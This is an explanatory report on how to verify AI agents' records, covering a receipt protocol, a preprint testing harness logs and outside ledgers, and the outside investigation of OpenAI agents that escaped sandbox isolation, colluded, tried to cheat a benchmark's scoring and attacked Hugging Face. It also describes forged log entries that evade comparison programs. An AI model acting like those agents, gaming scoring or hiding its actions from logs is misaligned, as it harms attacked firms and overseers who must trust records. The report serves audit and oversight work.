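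Figuera suggests three reasons why services might eventually adopt the protocol. One is that regulators could require it, and he points to the logging and retention duties in the EU's AI Act. But as he describes them, those duties concern high-risk AI systems and the firms that deploy them, so regulators would need a separate rule to cover a bank that only receives a call from an agent.

His second suggestion is to pay only services that issue receipts. x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests, already has something similar. Its *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional extension in which the server signs a receipt after it has been paid and has delivered the response. Server operators may want to offer receipts because customers can use them to post verified reviews or settle disputes, which could attract new customers. But the server returns the receipt to the client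 that paid, and doesn't encrypt it to an owner or publish it in a log. If that client is the contractor's agent, the contractor can discard an inconvenient receipt.

Finally, services that issue receipts might be able to charge more because customers trust them. Figuera admits this would be slow, since owners would first have to value receipts enough to pay for them. He doesn't discuss the risk to the services. A bank that signs a receipt for every call creates evidence that customers could use against it, and its lawyers may object.

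### Three services and two receipts

Suppose the contractor's log for 3 June lists three calls. The agent sent an invoice to a document-checking service, which approved it. The agent then paid €4,200 through the bank and emailed a payment notice to the supplier. The firm searches the transparency log and finds two valid receipts.

| Service | Receipt | What the firm can conclude | What it can't conclude |
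|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, independent of the contractor | Valid | The bank received a payment request with the firm's token and reported its response | That the agent requested no other payments |
| Document checker, owned by the contractor | Valid | The contractor committed to this account when the log added it | That anyone checked the invoice |
| Email provider, not participating | None | Nothing about the agent's emails | Whether the agent sent this email, several others or none |

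If the firm has the original request, it can compare the hashes and confirm the payee and the amount. Its bank statement will show whether the money left the account and whether there were other payments.

The bank's receipt doesn't corroborate the document check, because the bank would have issued the same receipt if the contractor had skipped the check and had its own service sign a receipt for it. Figuera's assumption that at least one called service is honest holds in this example, but an honest bank can vouch only for calls to the bank.

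Suppose the firm also finds a receipt from the bank for a €900 payment that is missing from the contractor's log. This is strong evidence that the log is incomplete, because the contractor can't forge the bank's signature.

A call that appears in the contractor's log but has no receipt is weaker evidence, because a receipt can be missing for several reasons. The email has none because the provider doesn't issue them. A receipt from the bank could be missing because the transparency log's operator withheld it or the bank's software crashed before submitting it. Figuera writes that either the agent is lying or the service is colluding, which leaves out these cases.

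The firm could ask the supplier whether the payment notice arrived. To find out whether the agent emailed anyone else, the firm would need the provider's delivery records, and those would cover only the accounts it knows about.

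## An experiment on agent records with one writer and with two

Figuera's receipts depend on services that so far have no reason to sign them. But a harness must also exchange messages with the language model and run programs on some machine, and an observer can record both without the harness's cooperation. The preprint *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such a record adds by comparing three ways to check a harness's log: the harness's own hash chain, a careful reader, and a second log written outside the harness.

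### Tasks, harnesses and readers

The agents in the experiment repaired software. Eight of the fourteen tasks recreate kinds of failure that occurred in production, such as a "dry run" option that still writes data. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of bugs in real projects. Dai and colleagues picked these six by a fixed rule so that they couldn't choose convenient ones.

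Five harnesses attempted every task twice, for at most seven minutes each time. Three of them (aider, cline and opencode) are products for programmers, while SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent are research tools. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose the actions in the first 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in another 140, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 84 runs with aider, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent.

Three language models, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then read the records one run at a time. Gemini read only the first set. The models had to list the agent's steps, name the fault, say whether the repair worked and judge whether anyone had altered the record. Along with the harness's record, they received the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, both of which the researchers had produced themselves. Thirty-three people repeated parts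 of this work on samples.

The models also had to quote the passages behind their answers, and a program labeled each quotation by its author. In one record, a tool's output showed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote that all checks had passed. The tool's output counts as "corroborated", but the agent's remark does not. This standard is lenient, because the harness recorded the tool's output and could have changed it. A stricter label, "witnessed", covers only text from outside the harness, here the researchers' two items. Five people judged 100 of the quotations and agreed with the program on 82.

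Dai and colleagues registered their procedures and predictions before each experiment. Of 59 predictions about the later experiments, 45 came true as written, and the preprint lists every one that failed. After seeing results, they added a few measures, including the "witnessed" label, and they identify these too.

### What sixteen frameworks record

The researchers also audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including the five harnesses, and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it. One of the three adds a checksum, which the framework also computes. The other thirteen keep no such log. The researchers also rated each framework's main session record on a finer scale, and found that fourteen frameworks either keep no durable session record or rewrite or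 delete it in normal operation.

A language model did most of this reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks but gave aider partial credit where the first gave none. People later reviewed that disagreement and decided on no credit, but they didn't check the other fifteen verdicts. They also checked 33 verdicts about other properties, such as test coverage, and agreed with 26. This agreement rate was just under the 80 percent threshold the researchers had set in advance, so they make no claims about those properties in the preprint.

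The sample consists mostly of coding tools with public source code. It excludes Claude Code, whose source isn't public. Four of the sixteen projects had been nearly dormant for a year. Source code can't show what a firm adds around a framework, such as a payment gateway with its own log. The audit shows that if a firm installs one of these frameworks and adds nothing, only the firm can vouch for the resulting log.

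An earlier scan by Nian and colleagues of six prominent open-source agent projects suggests the same. It produced 617 security findings, and they concluded that many of the basics needed to reconstruct an agent's actions were missing. But the scan examined code before any agent ran, so it couldn't measure how often a log differs from what happened.

### A valid chain on a false record

A hash chain is one of the easiest protections to add, so Dai and colleagues added one to aider and then made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In 14 others, it added a paragraph claiming that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The chain verified on all 28 records. Unlike the firm that deleted the €900 payment, aider didn't have to rebuild anything, because the entries were false or missing from the start.

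SWE-agent left gaps in its records without any interference. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of the 28 runs of SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, the record lacked calls the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing. Of these, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 included a setting that SWE-agent rejects, and two remain unexplained.

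SWE-agent rejected these replies, so the gaps mostly concern attempted actions rather than completed ones. They could still matter in an investigation. If a model's reply contained a call to delete a database along with two harmless calls, the saved record would contain no trace of the deletion call.

Such gaps were uncommon overall. The researchers compared 365 unaltered records with their outside log and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. The model also made a difference. Only 4 of SWE-agent's 28 records with Claude were misleading, compared with at least 12 of 28 with each of the other two models. A firm that has tested its logging with one model should therefore test it again after switching to another.

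### How well readers judge their evidence

A harness's record is very useful for finding out what went wrong. With the record and the researchers' two items, Claude named the fault in 91 percent of the first 140 runs, DeepSeek in 81 percent and Gemini in 74 percent. With only the final code, none of them exceeded 17 percent. The record doesn't account for all of the improvement, since Claude reached 64 percent with the two items alone.

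These scores may be too high, because language models graded the answers. On a sample of 25 answers based on the record, human graders accepted 12 and the models accepted 18. Claude was also reading runs in which it had chosen the actions. It scored somewhat lower on the other sets, 88 percent on GPT-5.5's runs and 83 percent on DeepSeek's.

The models were much worse at judging what their answers rested on.

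| Reader | Quotations it called corroborated | Quotations the program found corroborated | Overstatement | Quotations from outside the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 87% | 69% | 18 points | 22% |
| Gemini | 96% | 41% | 55 points | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 94% | 48% | 46 points | 16% |

A model overstates its evidence if, for example, it quotes the agent's remark that all checks passed and labels the remark as independent support. Worse, the program couldn't find 15 percent of DeepSeek's quotations anywhere in the material.

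Before GPT-5.5's runs, Dai and colleagues predicted that Claude would overstate its evidence there by at least 10 points. The gap was 30 points. The human check suggests that the program was, if anything, too generous in what it accepted as corroborated, which weakens the objection that the models merely understood the word differently. In seven of the 18 disagreements, the program had accepted something as corroborated that people classed as the agent's own words. The reverse happened once. In the other ten, people couldn't find the quotation.

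We can learn less about the readers from the last column of the table, because the researchers gave them only two items from outside the harness. Readers could use these items to establish what the fault was and how the code changed, but they had only the harness's own record of what happened in between.

This is a practical problem for firms that use a language model to review agent logs, because the model may find the right fault and still present the agent's own account as confirmed. A reviewer can avoid this by labeling quotations mechanically, as the researchers did.

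### Readers looking for alterations

To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. They repaired the script that made these alterations five times, until Claude could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. DeepSeek still picked correctly in 61 percent of pairs, so the alterations were better hidden from some models than from others.

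Each reader then saw one copy at a time. Each human verdict is the majority vote of three people. The last two columns, calculated from the counts in the preprint, give the factor by which a verdict should change the odds that a record was altered.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged | Effect of a flag on the odds | Effect of no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 49% | 5% | × 9.3 | × 0.54 |
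| Gemini | 85% | 42% | × 2.0 | × 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 49% | 20% | × 2.4 | × 0.64 |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% | × 3.8 | × 0.70 |

Gemini found the most alterations, but its flags are the weakest evidence of tampering. If an auditor expects one record in ten to be altered, a flag from Claude raises the probability that the record was altered to about 51 percent, while a flag from Gemini raises it to only about 18 percent. If Claude finds nothing wrong, the probability falls only to about 6 percent.

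The researchers had replaced repeated text in SWE-agent's logs with placeholders, which raised Gemini's overall false-alarm rate by about ten percentage points. Gemini flagged 18 of 20 clean SWE-agent records.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. The researchers showed Claude and DeepSeek the false aider records and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones. The samples are small, but neither model showed any sign of being able to tell the two kinds of record apart.

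When the researchers asked about faithfulness, Claude recognized the invented paragraph about passing tests in all 14 records. But when they asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14. DeepSeek flagged 11 of the 14 records with the paragraph, but it flagged as many honest records, so it did no better than chance.

Dai and colleagues conclude that "a second writer, not a better reader" makes a record count as evidence. Their results don't rule out that a better reader would help, and a stronger model might notice more of the clumsy additions and changes. But a cleanly removed reply leaves no trace, for the reason Zhao and colleagues proved in the email case.

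### Building the second log

The researchers ran every harness in a sandbox, a closed environment they controlled. All calls to the model went through a proxy, which copied the model's replies, its tool calls, and the tool results the harness sent back. The sandbox separately recorded which programs ran and which files they changed.

These observations went into a database table that the preprint calls the ledger. The accounts that write to it can add rows but can't change or delete them. The rows form hash chains, and a public timestamping service dates the latest hash. All this takes about 230 lines of code, and the proxy adds about a millisecond to each call.

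Two programs compare the ledger with the harness's record. One reports messages that passed through the proxy but are missing from the record. The other reports entries in the record that never passed through the proxy, which the harness must have invented or changed. Both programs search for matching text, so they don't depend on a model's judgment about what looks suspicious.

The ledger's benefit came from systematic comparison. On the false aider records, the programs found the missing reply in all 14 cases and the invented paragraph in all 14. Giving the ledger to the model readers helped much less. They quoted more text from outside the harness, but on the first set of runs their success at naming the fault changed by two points or less.

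### What the comparison found and missed

For the runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues fixed every comparison rule before the records existed. They later ran cline and opencode with GPT-5.5 under the same rules. A further test covered 115 records that they had not used to write the rules for matching entries.

| Test | Removed entries found | Invented entries found | Changed entries found | Total |
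|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 64 of 66 |
| GPT-5.5, cline and opencode | 21 of 21 | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 52 of 56 |
| Held-out records, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 109 of 115 |

One figure in the second row needs a caveat. The program registered in advance found only three of opencode's eight removed entries because it misread the exported database. It found all eight after the researchers fixed the error.

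The programs wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records in the first test and none of the 56 in the second. These figures depend on a list of exemptions, since harnesses legitimately write some entries that they never send to the model. For example, when a run ends, the harness may record the last tool result without sending it to the model, so the result never passes through the proxy. Without an exemption, the program would report that result as invented.

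With only the three kinds of exemption named beforehand, the programs flagged 37 of the 115 clean held-out records, about 32 percent. SWE-agent accounted for 27 of these because nobody had yet written an exemption for its final message. With the full list, which the researchers completed after seeing such records, the programs flagged only one.

The perfect result on GPT-5.5's runs is therefore good evidence that the rules work with a new model. It is weaker evidence that they work with a new harness, because the rules already covered the formats of all five harnesses. A firm that applies this method to its own harness should expect many false alarms at first.

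A correct report of a missing entry can also have an innocent cause. Of the 84 clean records from GPT-5.5's first runs, 15 produced such reports, all because SWE-agent had dropped calls. Dai and colleagues don't count these as false alarms, since the entries were missing. But an auditor would still have to find out whether the harness dropped a call by design or someone was hiding it.

Exemptions also give a dishonest operator somewhere to hide changes. The only changed entry missed in GPT-5.5's first runs was the final test result of a mini-swe-agent run, where the researchers' script had replaced "FAILED" with "PASSED". The program ignored this entry because final results were exempt. Someone falsifying a record would probably change the final test result too, since it is often what a reader most wants to know.

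The five invented entries that the programs missed in the held-out test are less worrying. The script made each invented entry by copying a real one and altering it slightly. Some copies still matched real text in the ledger, and others landed in a part of the record that the rules don't cover. When the researchers regenerated the invented entries under a stricter rule, the programs found 42 of 42, but the researchers kept 38 of 43 as the main result.

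To simulate a better-informed forger, the researchers gave DeepSeek the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's entries and had it add 100 false entries, in two rounds of 50. The original programs caught all 65 that contained new text but missed all 35 that reused something the model had really said. A forger could, for instance, copy a true report of success from one point in a run to another. After the first round, the researchers wrote a stricter rule, which caught all 50 false entries in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records that the original rules had passed.

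The researchers also compared clean records with the wrong ledgers, to check that the programs could still detect mismatches with the exemptions in place. The programs flagged all 190 records that they compared with the ledger from another run of the same task.

### When the harness lies to the model

The ledger's copy of the model's messages is only as truthful as what the harness sends. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues modified mini-swe-agent so that it reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the record. The proxy copied the false result into the ledger, so comparing the ledger with the record would not have revealed the error. This is a common-cause failure, since both accounts took the test result from the harness.

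The sandbox provided a better source because it observed programs' real exit codes outside the harness. An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, normally zero for success. The lie occurred in 11 of 14 runs, and checking the exit codes exposed all 11 without flagging any of 14 honest runs.

The model usually repaired the software anyway, so only two of these runs ended with the fault still present. The researchers asked Claude whether the repairs in those two runs had worked. It correctly said that both had failed when it saw only the harness's record, but wrongly said that both had succeeded when it also saw the ledger. Two cases are weak evidence, but a reader may be more easily misled when a lie appears in two records that look independent.

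Exit codes would expose a false report that a test had passed, but not a false document that the harness gave to the model. The comparison programs also don't check all of the sandbox's observations against the record, so if the harness changed a file without the model asking, the ledger would contain the event, but the main comparison would not report it.

### If the operator runs the ledger

The same researchers controlled the experiment's harness, sandbox and ledger. This was adequate for testing whether the comparison works, because they had no reason to falsify their own ledger. A firm in a dispute might have a reason to falsify its ledger. If the firm runs both the harness and the ledger, the ledger is separate from the harness but not independent of the firm.

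The firm could hide an entry without defeating the comparison programs, because whoever owns the database can remove its protections, delete the same entry from the ledger and the record, and rerun the comparison. The two would then agree. An outside timestamp kept by the other side could expose the change, with the same limits as a stored checkpoint. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their design trusts the operator.

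Even separating the ledger from the harness takes some care. In the early runs, each harness had access to database credentials that would have let it write entries in the sandbox's name, but none did. For the runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers gave the harness and the sandbox separate accounts and blocked every network route except the proxy. They recorded no successful connection that bypassed it.

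A ledger that the firm runs itself can still help find faults in the harness, as the gaps in SWE-agent's records show. It can also protect the firm from a contractor who supplies the harness but can't access the ledger. A supplier or customer who suspects the firm needs someone outside it to run the ledger or hold a copy.

The model's provider may have such a copy. For GPT-5.5's first 84 runs, the researchers retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls within 24 hours, and every one matched the proxy's log byte for byte. Both comparison programs produced the same findings with OpenAI's copies as with the proxy's. This is the strongest evidence in the preprint that the proxy recorded the messages accurately, because the researchers did not control OpenAI's servers.

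OpenAI returned copies of only 192 of cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316. All of these copies matched, but an auditor would have no outside copy of the remaining calls.

A firm can also prevent or remove these copies. According to OpenAI's *Delete chat completion*, a customer can delete a stored response only if it was created with the "store" setting on. OpenAI treats that setting as off for customers with a Zero Data Retention arrangement, even if a request turns it on. The firm can't rewrite what OpenAI holds, but it can suppress it, so the stored copy doesn't meet the working definition of an independent record either.

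An auditor who wants to rely on the provider should therefore arrange access before the period under review and ask the provider how many calls the firm's account made. Even a full set of calls would show only what the harness and the model sent each other. If the harness paid €900 without calling the model, OpenAI would have no record of the payment, and the auditor would have to ask the bank.

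## The outside investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Dai and colleagues controlled every system in their experiment, so they could collect whatever records they needed. Investigators of a real incident usually have to ask for records, often from the company whose conduct is in question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, were in this position after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators could and couldn't establish from the records OpenAI gave them.

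OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal server that supplied software packages. Many had impossible tasks, and they tried to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could cheat it. Agents reached the internet and found exposed credentials of Hugging Face users, and about 700 agents took part in an attack on the company between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an AI agent system of unknown origin. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity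 on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day and announced the connection on 21 July.

### Three investigations and their records

| Investigator | Records | Who selected them | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 agent transcripts, a copy of the agents' message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI, partly in response to requests | Nearly all transcripts from outside 7–13 July; parts of many others; messages sent through other channels |
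| OpenAI | Its own transcripts, security alerts and server data, plus files that agents had stored with an outside company | OpenAI | Parts of many transcripts; exact times for most actions |
| Hugging Face | More than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker | Hugging Face | Who ran the agents, which models they used and what they were trying to achieve |

METR and Redwood both published the outside findings, but these came from a single report by Wijk and colleagues, so they aren't two separate confirmations. OpenAI also hired security experts, including CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Unlike investigators who publish separately, these experts were hired to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

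### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

Each transcript in this investigation contained one agent's reasoning and actions, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The investigators had planned one two-day visit to OpenAI but made three visits totaling six days, and the evidence changed a good deal between visits.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Estimated coverage |
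|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Searches for signs of the intrusion | Not yet measured |
| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 | As before | About 30% of messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 more, some of them duplicates; about 1,300 in all | ExploitGym runs from 7–13 July that mentioned the main message board | A little over 90% of activity on the board |

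OpenAI built the first set by searching for terms such as the names of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a natural way to start, but it mainly finds kinds of activity the company already knows about. An agent that organized the work but never touched Hugging Face's servers could easily be missing from the set.

To measure the gap, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, of which about 300 clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25 percent of those. Allowing for agents that the search had missed, it estimated the true share at roughly 30 percent.

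The final set did much better. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. That conclusion is reasonable, although one unexplained message in a sample of 100 is also compatible with a true unexplained share of about 5 percent.

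However, OpenAI controlled both records compared in this test, whereas a firm that keeps a payment log does not control its bank's ledger. The test would probably have revealed a withheld transcript if the agent's messages were still on the board, but not if OpenAI had removed both. Nothing suggests that OpenAI removed both, but only a record from outside the company could rule it out.

Getting the larger set also took some persistence. On 3 August the investigators proposed collecting more data, but said they could continue with what they had if they described its limits. OpenAI chose the second option because gathering everything would take too long. Four days later the investigators submitted a draft saying they had probably seen only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI confirmed this with its own test and invited them back. The investigators couldn't compel OpenAI to provide anything,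 but they could publish a measured estimate of what was missing, which seems to have given OpenAI a reason to provide more.

### What the investigators had to take on trust

Wijk and colleagues couldn't retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They could ask OpenAI for more data, and it often agreed, but only for records they had some reason to think existed. They also couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

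The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for single actions. OpenAI said that it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for places where the time happened to appear in what an agent saw, for instance in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. They checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions, and found it accurate in most cases. The estimates are good enough to show that the attack grew rapidly on the morning of 11 July, but they are weaker evidence of which agent acted first when two acted minutes apart.

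OpenAI attested that the transcripts the investigators read at OpenAI were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. That assurance does not extend to the published report, from which OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information. OpenAI also limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, while a private version had more than 100. The investigators say that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but the investigators had seen the missing material and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about it.

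OpenAI says it copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then agents had administrator access to the system that stored the board, so they might have been able to change it. The investigators found no successful deletion and think a material change is unlikely, but they had no transcripts from the week between the end of the attack and the copy. A checkpoint of the board from 13 July, stored somewhere the agents couldn't reach, would have exposed any later change to messages posted by then.

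The investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They spot-checked its work, but it produced well over a thousand pages, and they often had to defer to it. One of their analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators never caught it lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had.

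### Who set the questions

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they concealed their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behavior.

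The outside investigation's scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence, which are the areas where OpenAI has the most to lose. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the package server. It resumed cyber evaluations two days later. OpenAI says the importance of the agents' messages was "not apparent" at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. That may well be true, but the outside investigators did not examine it.

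The investigators also relied on OpenAI's judgment about which events were part of the incident. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July, a period from which they saw only one transcript. Yet OpenAI's report describes agents using administrator access to run commands on the package server for about a week in that period. OpenAI treats this as a separate, earlier event and says the later attack used a different flaw. An outside investigator might have agreed after seeing the records, or might have wanted to know what the agents learned that week.

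METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators valued at roughly $400,000. The investigators also acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They write that this pressure affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

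A commenter on LessWrong's post of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms of access "extremely restrictive". The commenter blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, and wanted a neutral body with editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's more modest proposal that independent researchers conduct such investigations or at least review them. The early data at OpenAI were very incomplete, which supports the commenter's point about access. But the investigation had no legal power and still produced, within about a month, a detailed public account that was embarrassing to the company.

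### What the victim could confirm

Hugging Face had its own evidence, and OpenAI had no say over what Hugging Face kept or published. OpenAI's report describes how the two companies first connected their evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in a user's account at an outside company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. These matches are unlikely to be coincidental, so the link between the two incidents does not rest on OpenAI's admission alone.

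The two companies also agree that a malicious dataset gave the attacker a foothold on the machines that process datasets, and that the attacker then stole credentials and moved into other parts of the network. Hugging Face said that it cut off access on 13 July, which matches OpenAI's transcripts, where the investigators found agents discovering that day that their stolen credentials no longer worked.

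Hugging Face could not tell from its records whose agents these were. In its first disclosure, it said that it didn't know which model powered them, and considered both a hosted model and one that the attacker ran privately. As SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes, OpenAI supplied this information five days later. OpenAI could also see the number of agents more easily. Its transcripts showed hundreds working together, while Hugging Face still described "an autonomous AI agent" in its later timeline, which Willison (2026) linked to on 28 July.

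Motives are harder still to infer from a victim's logs. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's conclusion that the agent was trying to cheat the evaluation, having inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's datasets and reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think that most agents mainly wanted information about the scoring program. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the main motives of a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It labeled about 60 percent as wanting this information and about 30 percent as wanting solutions or other agents' work, but the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, but no one could resolve the difference from Hugging Face's records alone.

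Hugging Face also relied partly on records that were not its own. According to an excerpt quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions that the company was "able to recover" and drew on the agent's logs on a code sandbox. OpenAI did not write those logs, but they came from the activity of its agents. Hugging Face would have needed another source to find any action missing from them.

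A break-in can also make the victim a less reliable observer. According to OpenAI, agents had full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines and administrator rights in part of its network. They may have been able to alter any log stored there, so such a log would not meet this report's definition of an independent record. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention altered logs.

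Hugging Face also has its own interests. When it said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, it was reporting on its own security to customers whose trust it needed. On 16 July it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data. Its records are therefore better evidence of what OpenAI's agents did than of how well Hugging Face protected itself. Its analysis has the advantage of using GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, on its own machines. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data.

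### Did false entries reach the graders or monitors?

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7 percent, in places did not show what the agent had executed. Wijk and colleagues expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their search missed some known cases. All the examples they found were small, easily recognized tests. They looked for subtler or more extensive cases and found none, but they can't rule them out. They learned of the problem only after OpenAI provided the larger set of transcripts, so a report based on the first visit would have missed it.

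Commentators say that OpenAI's report reaches a more reassuring conclusion, that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that graders or monitors saw. The outside findings support this for graders. The agents believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't use one, so there was no such grader for a false entry to affect.

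The claim about monitors is harder to accept without more detail. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that they were running monitoring systems over the transcripts after the incident to look for severe deception. If those systems read the same transcripts the investigators received, they also read the false entries. OpenAI may have meant only the monitors running during the evaluation, or monitors that used a different log. A list of the monitors and the log each one read would probably settle the question. The outside evidence about the transcripts themselves is stronger, because the false entries were in files that OpenAI handed over as its record of events.

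### What the findings still support

Critics correctly object that neither report can prove its records are complete. OpenAI controlled the transcripts, the message board and the searches that selected from them, so Zhao and colleagues' argument applies here, with the whole company as the audited party.

Wijk and colleagues estimated that their transcripts contained a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board, and explained how they got the figure. They also warned that some agents had communicated elsewhere and that a small share of the attack might have come from other models.

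Many of the investigators' main findings don't need complete records. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, so a single genuine exchange between two of them shows that the isolation failed, and the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files. Missing transcripts could only add to the count of roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, although GPT-5.6 Sol's classification errors could raise or lower it. OpenAI is also unlikely to have invented the evidence for these findings, because they damage its reputation. In its own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its models communicated through unauthorized channels and compromised another company's systems.

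Findings that something didn't happen are less secure. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none that tried. Some activity was missing and an unreliable model did most of the searching, so this is good evidence that such attempts were rare, but not that there were none. The same caution applies to the finding that agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people.

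An investigator with access to both companies' data could run a stricter test by comparing the 17,600 recovered actions in Hugging Face's records with OpenAI's transcripts and looking for actions missing from either. Wijk and colleagues instead relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack, since they were studying the agents' behavior.

Even a perfect match would cover only Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that its agents also used an account at one outside company and broke into a customer's application at another. The investigators' scope did not include whether the agents attacked anyone else for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face. Checking OpenAI's answer to that question would require records from the other possible targets, some of which may not know they have anything to look for.

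## A proposal to grade how independent an audit is

METR and Redwood were not part of OpenAI or Hugging Face, but OpenAI supplied every transcript, and an OpenAI model read most of them for METR and Redwood. Describing the investigation only as "independent" leaves out both facts. In a September 2026 preprint, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing that word with three grades. They have since revised the preprint, partly because an outside researcher replicated their calculations and raised objections.

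### Three grades from 0 to 3

The principal grade (P) depends on who controls the auditor. The substrate grade (S) depends on which technical components the auditor's AI shares with the audited agent, including the model, alignment data, tools, hosting, and the guardrails that filter what the AI may read or do. The evidence grade (E) depends on who could have altered the evidence without detection.

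| Grade | Who controls the auditor (P) | What the two AI systems share (S) | What the evidence is (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited party itself | Everything, including the model family and version | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team under the same management | Less than everything, but still the tools | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organization that the audited party pays | Neither the vendor nor the tools | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses |
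| 3 | An organization that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | As little as possible: models from several vendors, plus a fixed-rule program for the most important checks | Records made under remote attestation, or with cryptographic proof of how a model produced them |

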